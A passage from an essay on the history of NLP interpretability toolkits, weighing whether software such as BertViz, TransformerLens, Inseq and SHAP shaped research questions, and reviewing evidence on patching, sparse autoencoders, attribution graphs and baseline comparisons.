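Demand from people affected by automated decisions may explain why so many papers dealt with single predictions, which saliency methods are designed to explain. That demand accounts less well for attention viewers and probes, since a map of 144 attention heads would not help a rejected loan applicant. Public concern did influence the work on bias, however. It had already led to test sets such as WinoBias, which Vig and colleagues could adapt, so a causal study of gender was easier to set up than one of, say, sarcasm.

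Reviewers and editors are another possible cause. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many researchers in NLP interpretability struggled to find an audience before ACL created a track for their work in 2020. Researchers in that position had good reason to offer something besides understanding, and all four of the early causal studies did. Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's grammar, and Bau and colleagues controlled its translations. Voita and colleagues shrank a model with hardly any loss of quality, while Michel and colleagues made BERT up to 17.5% faster by pruning half its heads. Interventions that made a model better, smaller or faster could appeal to reviewers who didn't care how it worked. An intervention that only showed that a head was unimportant offered them less, whether or not a toolkit made it easy.

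Attention maps had a different advantage, which was that they looked good on the page. By 2015 one translation paper was comparing the sharpness of its grids with another's, so the custom of printing them was well under way before BertViz existed. This only partly supports the demand-side view, because researchers wanted a figure, which isn't quite the same as wanting to know how a model works.

### Early adopters and newcomers

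The critic can reply that almost all this evidence concerns pioneers. Vig, Belinkov, Gehrmann and Voita knew what they wanted to ask and could write the code to investigate it, so the tools they built or methods they published in 2018 and 2019 reflected their interests. A student who arrived in 2021 found existing tools that put attention at the centre of the screen, and may have taken this as a guide to what the field considered important. If so, software that reflected the pioneers' interests would have shaped what later researchers chose to study.

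The history of the pioneers can't rule out the possibility that tools shaped the field through its newcomers. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 of whom do causal work. Then 200 newcomers join, and because of the available tools, only 20 of them choose causal work. The overall share doing causal work falls from 20% to about 13%, though none of the original researchers has changed course. These numbers are invented, but the field did grow quickly in these years, so its later character depended heavily on the people who joined.

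There is some evidence that newcomers inherit a narrow view of a field. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. They think this leaves many newcomers unaware of earlier work, including causal studies much like their own. If a guide can narrow newcomers' view, a toolkit's default display presumably can too. But these guides introduced people to a community that favours interventions, so beginners' materials can also steer people towards causal work.

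Newcomers in 2019 found a similar mix of research. Hugging Face's *BERTology* page recommends several studies, including one by Michel and colleagues that removes attention heads, an analysis of attention by Clark and colleagues, and a well-known probing study. A student who followed these links would have found both causal and correlational work, while one who started with BertViz would have found only attention, with causal analysis listed under future work.

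A comparison of first papers would make the reply easier to judge. If newcomers who started after 2019 asked fewer causal questions than those who started in 2017 or 2018, while established researchers asked as many as before, the critic would have a good case. The case would be stronger if the difference were largest among students whose groups used the viewers. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, although the papers and publication records are public.

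## What happened when access or display changed

The pioneers of causal work could write their own code, so we can learn little from their careers about what a toolkit does for people who can't. Better evidence comes from times when software or models became easier or harder to use while researchers' interests presumably stayed the same for a while. If premise 2 is right and toolkits changed researchers' questions, new questions should have followed these changes. The demand-side view is more plausible if researchers only pursued their old questions faster.

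### From Garçon to TransformerLens

Researchers at Anthropic built Garçon to study the insides of language models too large for one computer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *Garcon* that people usually studied small models in a notebook with PyTorch hooks, and that there was no obvious way to do the same once a model ran on several machines. Garçon keeps the model on a server, and a researcher sends it short functions that run at named points inside the network. A function can save the activation at that point or overwrite it, so reading a neuron and ablating it take about the same effort. It can also keep a running tally, so the team could feed in millions of training texts and keep only the ten tokens that activated each neuron most, which gives a general but correlational result.

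The team came to use Garçon for "essentially all" of its interpretability work. It helped even with small models, because keeping a model loaded on a server shortens the wait for a first plot. But the team was already spending much of its time on circuits and wrote Garçon, about 1,000 lines of code, to extend that research to larger models, so the tool doesn't seem to have prompted its interest in circuits. Nor did everyone switch to large models immediately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the research paper released with Garçon, analysed networks of at most two layers.

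Neel Nanda, one of Garçon's authors, lost access to it when he left Anthropic. In the documentation of TransformerLens, the free library he released in 2022, he recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He could find excellent software for using and training models, but very little for studying how they work internally. He modelled TransformerLens's main features on Garçon's. Once GPT-2 is loaded, a single line of code runs it and saves its internal activations, and users can add functions that edit, remove or replace them.

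Nanda's case comes close to a controlled test on one person, because he lost his tools while his interests stayed the same. He rebuilt the tools instead of settling for attention maps. But like Vig, he was an expert programmer, and a beginner in the same position might well have chosen another topic.

Nanda wanted to help such beginners. He told them that mechanistic interpretability had many important problems that needed only a small model and little computing power. His library loads every model into a common format, so he could use the same code to look for induction heads in 40 models, which made it very easy to ask whether different models have them. He also published tutorials, a reading list and *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, so many newcomers got their questions and their tools from the same person. If they went on to study circuits in small models,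 the list of problems may have influenced them as much as the code did.

There is little evidence of how use of the library grew. Its documentation lists eight pieces of research done with it, and Nanda is an author of five. One project traces a circuit in a four-layer model with attention but no feed-forward networks. Another uses probes to find neurons, so researchers also did correlational work with a library designed for intervention. The library's maintainers chose these examples, so they may not be typical.

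The library grew from supporting more than 50 models, according to an older description preserved in ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens*, to more than 9,000 in version 3, though support for a model doesn't mean anyone has studied it. The number of mechanistic papers also rose steeply after 2022, as premise 2 would predict, but the release of ChatGPT and the surge of general interest in language models during those years could also explain the rise.

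### Why researchers kept using small models

When companies release a better model that anyone can download, interpretability researchers gain access to it without any change in their toolkits. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NNsight, examined how quickly researchers took up such models. From the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field, they kept the 184 that ran experiments on the internals of open Transformers and appeared in 2019 or later. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%.

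Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although stronger open models existed. The median open model released in 2019 and 2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

These papers were selected for the purposes of the 2024 survey, so they are not a random sample. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also had to estimate scores for BERT and similar models from those of other models of about the same size. Some papers from early 2023 must report experiments that began before the stronger models came out. On the other hand, recording only the largest model in each paper makes the field look more up to date than it was.

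Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering is partly to blame. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory, so a researcher has to split it across at least thirteen of the 80-gigabyte H100 cards that well-funded laboratories use. NDIF, the service they built alongside NNsight, loads large models once and lets many researchers share them. The US National Science Foundation awarded it $9 million, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

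Engineering explains less about how researchers chose between a tiny model and a medium-sized one. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching in four libraries on a machine with four H100 cards. In each library, a batch of 32 prompts took about a third of a second on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A researcher with such a machine would have little reason to stay with GPT-2 to save time. Many researchers didn't have one. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), experiments on the largest open models are too expensive for most academic laboratories.

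Newer evidence suggests that the habit has lasted. In 2026 Orgad and colleagues still complained that much research used small models and simplified tasks. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms* (October 2026) uses the smallest GPT-2 for three of its tasks and the four-layer model from the TransformerLens list for another, even though its experiments ran on H100s. There is a good reason for this choice. Checking whether an automatic method finds the right circuit requires a model whose reference circuit has already been worked out, and for these tasks that means the old models.

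Questions about training also determine which models a researcher can use, and a better toolkit wouldn't change that. Checking whether a circuit appears in every training run requires several copies of a model, trained from different random starting points or saved at different stages. Few developers release these, but *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points researchers to two exceptions, Pythia and OLMo 2.

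Scientists in other fields also prefer small models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) measured which AI models scientists in all fields adopted. In 2015 the average model they adopted was 5.4 times as large as the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average one they adopted. Chemists and sociologists don't use TransformerLens, so interpretability software can't be the main cause of a gap this widespread.

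### Free access to a 70-billion-parameter model

A European pilot project came closer to an experiment. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes giving 16 researchers free remote access for about six weeks to three main models: the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion. The organisers had picked the 16 from 29 applicants, partly because these researchers needed a lot of computing power.

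The participants nevertheless worked mostly with GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and used the largest one only occasionally. Activation patching and the logit lens, which only observes the model, were among the most popular features. Many applicants had said in advance that they planned to trace circuits or train sparse autoencoders, so they had at least some of their questions before they started.

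The largest model was also the most awkward to use. It occupied five of the server's eight graphics cards, and models spread over several cards sometimes crashed. Downloading activations could take half an hour. Anyone with six weeks and a new system to learn might sensibly start with GPT-2 and never move on from it. Few participants gave feedback, and those who did asked for compact new models as well as larger ones. About half estimated that the system saved them 10% to 30% of their time, which suggests it mainly sped up work they already wanted to do. But six weeks is probably too short for a tool to change anyone's research interests.

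### Inseq and generated text

Most of these cases concern the choice of model, but Sarti and colleagues, who built Inseq, made a bolder claim about the choice of question. They wrote in 2023 that interpretability research had largely overlooked text generation, "partly due to a lack of dedicated tools".

They also give a reason that has little to do with tools, the much larger number of scores that generated text requires. For a model that labels a review of 20 tokens, a saliency method returns 20 scores and needs one backward pass. If the model translates the review into 20 tokens instead, the number of scores, including those for words it has already written, is

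$$20 \times 20 + (0 + 1 + \dots + 19) = 400 + 190 = 590$$

and the gradients take about 20 backward passes. Inseq reduces the code to three lines, but somebody still has to run those passes and interpret 590 numbers.

Researchers were already interpreting translation models before Inseq was released. Besides Bahdanau's attention grids, Sarti and colleagues cite a 2017 study that altered the input to expose biases in translation systems, and several from 2019 onwards that used gradients to study word alignment and other questions. By 2022 others were using attribution scores to detect translations that a model had made up. LIT and Ecco already offered some support for generated text, and Inseq took most of its methods from Captum. Researchers lacked convenient code to connect these parts, but this "lack of dedicated tools" was an inconvenience and is a doubtful explanation for years of neglect.

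Sarti and colleagues, who built Inseq, first used it to revisit an old question, gender bias in machine translation. Like earlier researchers, they tested a translation model with the gender-neutral Turkish pronoun. They put 49 occupations into the same short sentence, and the model chose *she* for only five. They then added a new measurement, how much the occupation mattered to the choice of pronoun. With plain gradients, it mattered somewhat more for occupations with a very uneven balance of men and women. The rank correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Inseq can display a single translation in detail, but here they used it to look for a pattern across many.

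Nobody seems to have checked what Inseq's other users studied. Even if research on generated text had risen sharply, it would be hard to credit Inseq, because ChatGPT had come out only a few months earlier and could also explain the rise. Orgad and colleagues complain that many mechanistic studies still have the model predict a single token, which suggests that easier attribution didn't change the whole field. But mechanistic researchers mostly use other software, so Inseq had little chance to influence them.

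### LIME and SHAP outside NLP

Doctors, economists and other scientists who work with language models rarely write their own interpretability code, so the available packages should matter more to them. Many choose LIME or SHAP. Both methods treat the model as a black box, so users don't need to know about attention heads or hidden states.

SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the words of the input, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. It considers every order in which one could add the words, and averages how much each word changes the output when it joins. Take the phrase *not good*, with invented probabilities that a review is positive:

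| Words present | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| *not* | 0.4 |
| *good* | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.2 |

If *not* comes first, it lowers the probability by 0.1. If it comes after *good*, it lowers it by 0.7. Its score is the average:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(0.4 - 0.5) + (0.2 - 0.9)] = -0.4$$

The same calculation gives *good* a score of +0.1, and the two scores add up to the total change from 0.5 to 0.2. Twenty words have over a million combinations, so the software uses shortcuts. A package that handles the calculations and draws the plot is attractive to someone whose main subject is cancer or inflation.

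Calderon and Reichart attribute the two methods' popularity partly to this easy software. But NLP researchers could download the same free packages and relied on them less, so availability alone can't explain the difference between the fields. An easy way to switch off an attention head would have been of little use to people with little interest in a model's internal parts. Convenient software may explain why a doctor picks SHAP over integrated gradients, which also scores the input, but not why the doctor wants to know which words in a patient's notes mattered.

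Once large language models arrived, anyone could ask a model to explain its answer in plain English. Calderon and Reichart found that nearly half of the interpretability papers outside NLP used such explanations. This is probably the clearest case of researchers changing their practice when something became easy, although secrecy also contributed. The companies behind the best-known models did not release the parameters, so researchers could not compute gradients but could still ask for a written explanation. The change was mainly in method, since a written explanation, like a SHAP plot, usually addresses why the model gave one particular output.

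### What data scientists saw in the plots

The way a tool displays results can also change what people believe, regardless of the question they started with. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence, though it studied data scientists working with tables of numbers, not NLP researchers working with text.

Kaur and colleagues gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each participant also got a short tutorial and one of two interpretability tools. Some used SHAP, and the others used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve for each feature, such as age, so that a plot of the curves shows the model itself. The researchers had planted several problems in the data and asked questions that should have led participants to notice them.

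| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A model from 1994 proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicates | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Level of education recorded in two ways | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours sorted into four broad groups | 3 of 11 |
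| Too few examples | A request to improve the model from 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems and rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced a spike at 38, and one participant decided that it "makes sense" because the plot showed it so clearly. Another trusted SHAP because a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". That remark should worry anyone who releases a toolkit, since it suggests that some users take availability as a sign of quality.

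The last row of the table reflects well on the tools' users. Most participants realised, at least when asked directly, that explanations of 20 individual errors weren't enough to improve the model as a whole.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people, randomly assigning each to one of the two tools and to either normal or manipulated plots. To manipulate the plots, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. People who saw these plots had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to put the model into use. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model ready for use.

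The GAM group read the plots more accurately than the SHAP group and found the task less demanding. Kaur and colleagues assigned the tools at random, so differences in participants' interest can't explain this result. However, the two tools explained different models, which had about the same accuracy.

The study supports the claim that a display can make people overconfident. It doesn't show that pictures are worse than numbers, because every group saw pictures. It also doesn't show which questions people would have chosen, since Kaur and colleagues supplied them. NLP researchers may be better at spotting a nonsensical plot, and the more experienced participants were somewhat less easily misled. But the early enthusiasm for attention maps suggests that expertise offers limited protection.

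### When attention weights got in the way

The ideal test of premise 2, as described earlier, is an update that hides an output to make a program faster. Something close to this has happened with attention weights.

The older way to compute attention, known as eager, works out every weight, stores the whole table and then uses it to average the value vectors. For a text of 512 tokens, the smaller BERT's 144 heads produce about 38 million weights. Newer "fused" code avoids storing them. If $s_{ij}$ is the match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$, the head's output is

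$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The fused code goes through the tokens in blocks, keeps running totals for the top and bottom of this fraction, and divides one by the other at the end. The output is the same apart from rounding, but the full table of weights never exists in memory, so the software cannot return it. Attention weights used to be easy to study partly because the model computed and stored them anyway, an advantage that fused code removes.

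The Hugging Face library now uses a fused attention method called SDPA by default, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*. In December 2023, the library's programmers were working out the rules for choosing between methods. In a code review that month, the developer fxmarty explained that the library would silently fall back to eager code if SDPA wasn't available and the user hadn't asked for a particular method.

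The change made attention maps slower and slightly more troublesome to make, but they remained available. The library had never returned attention weights unless users requested them. When the company extended SDPA to BERT, requesting the weights triggered a warning and a switch to the slower eager code, according to the documentation in Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*. Users can also select eager code with a single argument.

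Requesting attention weights from Llama and several related models could trigger an error in the mask that marks which tokens to ignore. *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug* corrected the error and added tests to check that the fast and slow code gave matching outputs. Before then, some users may have been looking at attention from a slightly different computation than the one the model normally performed.

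Fused code caused worse trouble for ablation. SDPA didn't support the head mask either. Hugging Face's documentation for BioGPT, a model of biomedical text, warned that any method except eager would ignore the mask. A researcher who missed this could try to switch off a head, see the same prediction and conclude that the head did nothing. Hugging Face has since removed head masks from most models, while attention weights are still available with eager code. The update might have tested whether researchers would give up attention maps, but it also made one of the simplest causal experiments harder.

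There is little evidence that practice changed. In the forum thread *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user of the speech recogniser Whisper wanted the faster code but needed a timestamp for each word, which seemed to work only with the eager attention code. This example shows that some people want attention weights for practical reasons, but it doesn't show how many researchers stopped drawing attention maps. Feature attribution had been declining in NLP since 2017, so a further decline after 2023 wouldn't be evidence that fused code was the cause.

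Different models got the new code at different times, which allows a better comparison. Falcon, Cohere and DBRX had SDPA before BERT did. If convenience influences researchers' choices, attention maps should have become rarer first in papers about the models that changed first. The people who study Falcon differ from those who study BERT, so a study would have to compare each group with its own earlier papers, and nobody seems to have tried this.

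TransformerLens now includes code that constructs an attention matrix for Mamba-2, which has no ordinary attention heads, so that users can compare the model with a Transformer. This extra work suggests that some researchers still want attention maps, though years of looking at them in other tools may have helped create that demand.

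## What this means for current interpretability tools

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 use tools that display different quantities from BertViz, but the same two distinctions apply. A display covers one input or many, and the researcher either observes the model unchanged or changes it. Feature pages, attribution graphs and patching libraries each make a different question easy to answer.

### Feature pages

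A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to split the model's activity into parts that are easier to name. It learns a long list of directions, known as features, and describes each hidden state as a sum of only a few of them. For a hidden state $h$, the activation of feature $f$ is

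$$z_f = \sigma(w_f \cdot h + b_f)$$

Training determines $w_f$ and $b_f$, and $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero, so most features are inactive on most tokens. By mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of parameters.

Neuronpedia, a public website, has pages for millions of these features. To make a page, software runs a large collection of text through the model, records $z_f$ at every token and sorts the results. The page shows the passages with the highest values and a short label that another language model wrote after reading such passages. The easiest question to answer from the page is therefore which texts activate the feature most. This question is general because the search covers a whole corpus, but the evidence is correlational because the software runs the model without changing it.

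The passages also come from the extreme end of the feature's activation range. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens and the page shows 20 of them. The reader sees 0.2% of the cases, and many of the others may be about something else. The top examples for a single neuron can also suggest conflicting interpretations in different datasets, as Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 (cited in Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

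Automatic labels can also be redundant. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that can label concepts in much the same way. The first ten labels in its example include "Entity Names", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", which could easily be three names for one concept.

Neuronpedia lets visitors intervene as well. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *Murano*, compared eight tools and found that Neuronpedia offers steering but not activation patching. One common form of steering holds a feature at a chosen value $\alpha$ while the model writes:

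$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction that the autoencoder associates with the feature. The result is causal evidence, usually about one prompt at a time.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a variant that adds a fixed amount of $d_f$, using a feature of Google's Gemma 2 that was active on the word *California*. At a strength of 420, two of the generated texts contained broken or repeated word fragments. At 2,000, all four collapsed into repetitions of *California* or *Sacramento*. Results at such high strengths show that the feature can make the model produce the word, but not whether the model relies on the feature when writing normally about the state.

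### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, starts from one prompt and one predicted word. It replaces the feed-forward networks, which are hard to interpret, with substitutes called transcoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce what a feed-forward network does, but works through sparse features like those of an autoencoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One feature may represent Jordan and another sport, and together they may activate a feature for talk about basketball.

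To draw the graph, the software runs the original model on the prompt. It keeps the attention weights from that run fixed and adds correction terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. With those parts fixed, each feature's contribution to a later one is its activation times a connection weight. For example, if a feature for plural subjects had an activation of 3 on *keys* and a connection weight of 0.5 to a feature for plural verbs, it would contribute 1.5. The software calculates all the contributions, discards the weak ones and draws the rest as arrows that lead from the input words to the prediction.

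The graph makes it easy to ask which features led to this word in this prompt. Like the loan customer's question, this is a causal question about a single case, but the arrows trace influence in the replacement model. If the original model gets the same answer differently, the graph describes the replacement accurately but not the original. A researcher can check by changing a feature's direction in the original model and seeing whether the output moves as the arrows predict. Since the attention weights stay fixed, the graph also leaves out why a head attended to *keys*, which a BertViz user might have wanted to know.

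### Patching libraries

Patching libraries typically display the effect of patching each component as a grid of layers and heads or of layers and token positions. These experiments now take little code. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It can find and evaluate a circuit in four lines of Python, and its recommended method uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed 17 statements to patch every attention head of GPT-2 in turn with their own library, Murano, and 35 using NNsight directly.

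Suitable prompts are now harder to get than code. Most patching methods need pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Such pairs already exist for standard tasks, such as the one with sentences about Mary and John. Seth and colleagues think circuit discovery has largely stayed on those tasks because new pairs take work to write.

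CircuitKIT can build pairs from a user's own data table. In a test on requests that a model should refuse, it kept 265 of 334 rows and dropped the others because the lengths didn't match. However, Murano's main demonstration uses the Mary and John task on the smallest GPT-2.

| Display | Easiest question | Inputs covered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top passages on a feature page | Which texts activate this feature most? | A corpus | Correlational |
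| Steering on a feature page | What does the model write when this feature is forced up? | One prompt | Causal |
| Attribution graph | Which features led to this word? | One prompt | Causal in the replacement model, a hypothesis about the original |
| Patching grid | Which components change the answer on this kind of prompt? | One prompt or a set from the same template | Causal |

The newer tools make causal questions much easier to investigate than BertViz did, but none of them makes it as easy to check whether a result holds for ordinary text outside the template.

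### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Easy causal tests can also produce confident mistakes. Makelov and colleagues studied a refined kind of patching that copies only one direction within a component's activation. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are activations from two runs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

They built a tiny network to show what can go wrong. It takes a number and returns the same number, using three hidden units. The first unit holds the input, but nothing reads it. The second is always zero, although the output would count it twice if it ever became active. The third holds the input and passes it on:

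$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

An input of 1 gives hidden values of $(1, 0, 1)$, and an input of 5 gives $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching from the second run into the first along a direction that mixes the first two units equally changes the hidden values to $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch uses a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which the network never uses. Yet the output changes from 1 to 5, exactly as it would if the patch had replaced the network's stored input.

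Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2. In the Mary and John task, the model uses information about which name came first. They searched one feed-forward layer for the direction that, when patched, most changed the model's preference between the names. On their scale, 0% means no change and 100% means the preference has disappeared.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
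|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the whole hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the entire layer slightly strengthens the right answer, so it is suspicious that a single direction has a large effect. Such directions are also easy to find by accident, because the layer has 3,072 internal values but passes on only 768, which leaves at least three quarters of its dimensions with no effect on anything later. The direction in the whole hidden state looks much more genuine, because it keeps nearly all of its effect when the part of it that can't affect anything later is removed.

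Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the third unit of the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the real route. Without its disconnected part, a patch there moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the right answer would fail the check too. They also read the 4.2% as simply a failure to find anything, since their own studies have reached about 85% on a comparable measure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this second point, arguing that several components often share one job, and that three that each shifted the preference by half would together reliably change the answer.

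The reply shows that the check isn't a reliable detector, but it doesn't justify inferring a mechanism just because a patch succeeds. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the whole hidden state where possible. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice, and also selects directions for being independent of one another instead of for having a large patching effect. The second precaution seems more important for tool builders, because software that searches for the largest effect will tend to find a large one.

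Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction. When Bayat Makou and colleagues patched GPT-2's heads one at a time, the three heads known to copy the right name had the strongest effects. But when they replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the model's preference for the right name rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, probably because backup heads took over.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

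A method can give meaningful results and still perform worse than a much simpler one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's list, using two sizes of Gemma 2. In the detection test, each method had to recognise texts that contained a concept. In the steering test, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

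A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{1}} = 1.5$$

and an answer with a zero on any of them scores zero. For detection, the score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

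| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

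The difference in means is the average hidden state for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. This method and prompting beat the autoencoder on both tests. Even word counts were far better than the labelled features at detection, although they may have benefited from the verbal habits of the language model that wrote the test texts. Integrated gradients, which AllenNLP Interpret offered in 2019, did worse than guessing.

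The two autoencoder rows matter most for feature pages. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering with the feature was no better at producing the concept. They blame the poor results partly on Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. They looked for features whose activity matched a tag such as *baseball* and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. They had also filtered the features by a rough measure of causal effect, but leaving out this filter made little difference, and features selected only by correlation were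 "surprisingly causal".

Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some well-labelled features can be used to change a model's behaviour. They chose the features that best matched some tag, whereas AxBench had to find a feature for each concept on a fixed list. Someone visiting an ordinary feature page still has to try the feature to find out whether it works this way.

Circuit methods need similar comparisons. MIB, another benchmark, ranks circuit-finding methods on a fixed set of tasks, but Seth and colleagues note that users can't add their own data. CircuitKIT therefore compares each circuit with random ones of the same size. On Gemma 2 and the Mary and John task, its circuit had a perfect patching score of 1.00, but the model's preference for the right name was only 1.2 times as strong as with a random circuit. This is partly because the circuit kept 70% of the model's components, and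 almost any circuit that large will do something useful.

Seth and colleagues also tested whether circuits help with further training. They updated only the 30% of the model that a circuit marked as important and compared this with updating a random 30%. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, accuracy differed by an average of −0.001.

### Five proposals for designers

These results, together with the history of the earlier toolkits, suggest several changes to what the software puts on screen.

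A tool could show a control result beside every score, obtained by running the same procedure where there should be little or nothing to find. Random tags provided this control for probes. For patching, a row for the whole layer would have put −8% next to the 46.7%, and a random circuit would have provided a comparison for Gemma's perfect 1.00. Random circuits take more computing time, because each one needs its own evaluation and one draw isn't enough. Users might also trust a bad control, a danger that the reply to Makelov and colleagues demonstrates.

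Explanations of single examples need to be accompanied by a summary of many. Poché and colleagues describe a user debugging an emotion-recognition model whose highlighted words look plausible even though some of its predictions are wrong. A summary over whole classes then suggests that the model confuses fear with sadness, and the user traces the errors to class numbers that don't match between two data sources. Highlights on individual sentences would hardly have revealed this. A feature page could summarise by showing a random sample of passages from the whole range of activation next to those that activate the feature most. The choice of corpus affects the result, however. Such summaries can take little computing. Interpreto extracts and labels 20 concepts from 100 news articles in under three minutes on a gaming graphics card.

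The third proposal is to make intervening on a model as easy as displaying its internals. In *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), the same expression, `model.layers_output[5]`, reads a layer's output or overwrites it, so a user who knows how to read a hidden state also knows how to change it. BertViz had no such feature, and Jesse Vig needed a separate project to test the head he had found. Making interventions easier also leads to more misleading ones of the kinds just described, which is a reason to introduce the intervention feature and the control result together.

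Plots could also be labelled with the question they answer, because two scores for the same circuit can differ widely. Seth and colleagues found a refusal circuit in a small Qwen model and tested it in two ways. When the rest of the model received activations from harmless requests, the circuit preserved 85% of the gap in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. When they switched the rest off, the model leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than it normally did with harmless ones. CircuitKIT's printed summary calls such scores "Pillar 1 (Patching)" and "Pillar 2 (Ablation)". A newcomer would learn more from "How much of the behaviour remains if the rest of the model receives activations from a different prompt?" and "How much of the behaviour remains if the rest is switched off?"

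Labels like these take almost no effort to add, but the evidence that they would work is indirect. Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could read too much into about half of the claims in their sample, and Poché and colleagues warn that users can mistake their library's output for causal explanations. An experiment like the one Kaur and colleagues ran with data scientists could test whether people read the labels.

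Finally, tools could include simple baselines. AxBench provides the strongest evidence for this. Its 144 training examples per concept cost less than $0.00006 each to generate, so the data for a difference-in-means baseline costs under a cent per concept. Choosing a fair comparison is harder. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the model was trained to obey prompts, and they describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. A company that wants a chatbot to mention baseball should just ask it to, but a researcher can't find out that way whether a feature represents baseball.

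The four recent libraries already provide some of this, according to their own papers.

| Proposal | nnterp | Interpreto | CircuitKIT | Murano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control result | Tests of the software only | Optional scores from adding and deleting words | Random circuits of equal size | Unaltered output for comparison |
| Summary of many inputs | Not described | Importance of concepts for a whole class | Scores over a dataset | Averages over a batch |
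| Easy intervention | Yes | On input words | Yes | Yes |
| Question on the plot | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Simple baselines | Not described | Single neurons and classical statistics | Random choice and size of weights | Difference in means; linear probes |

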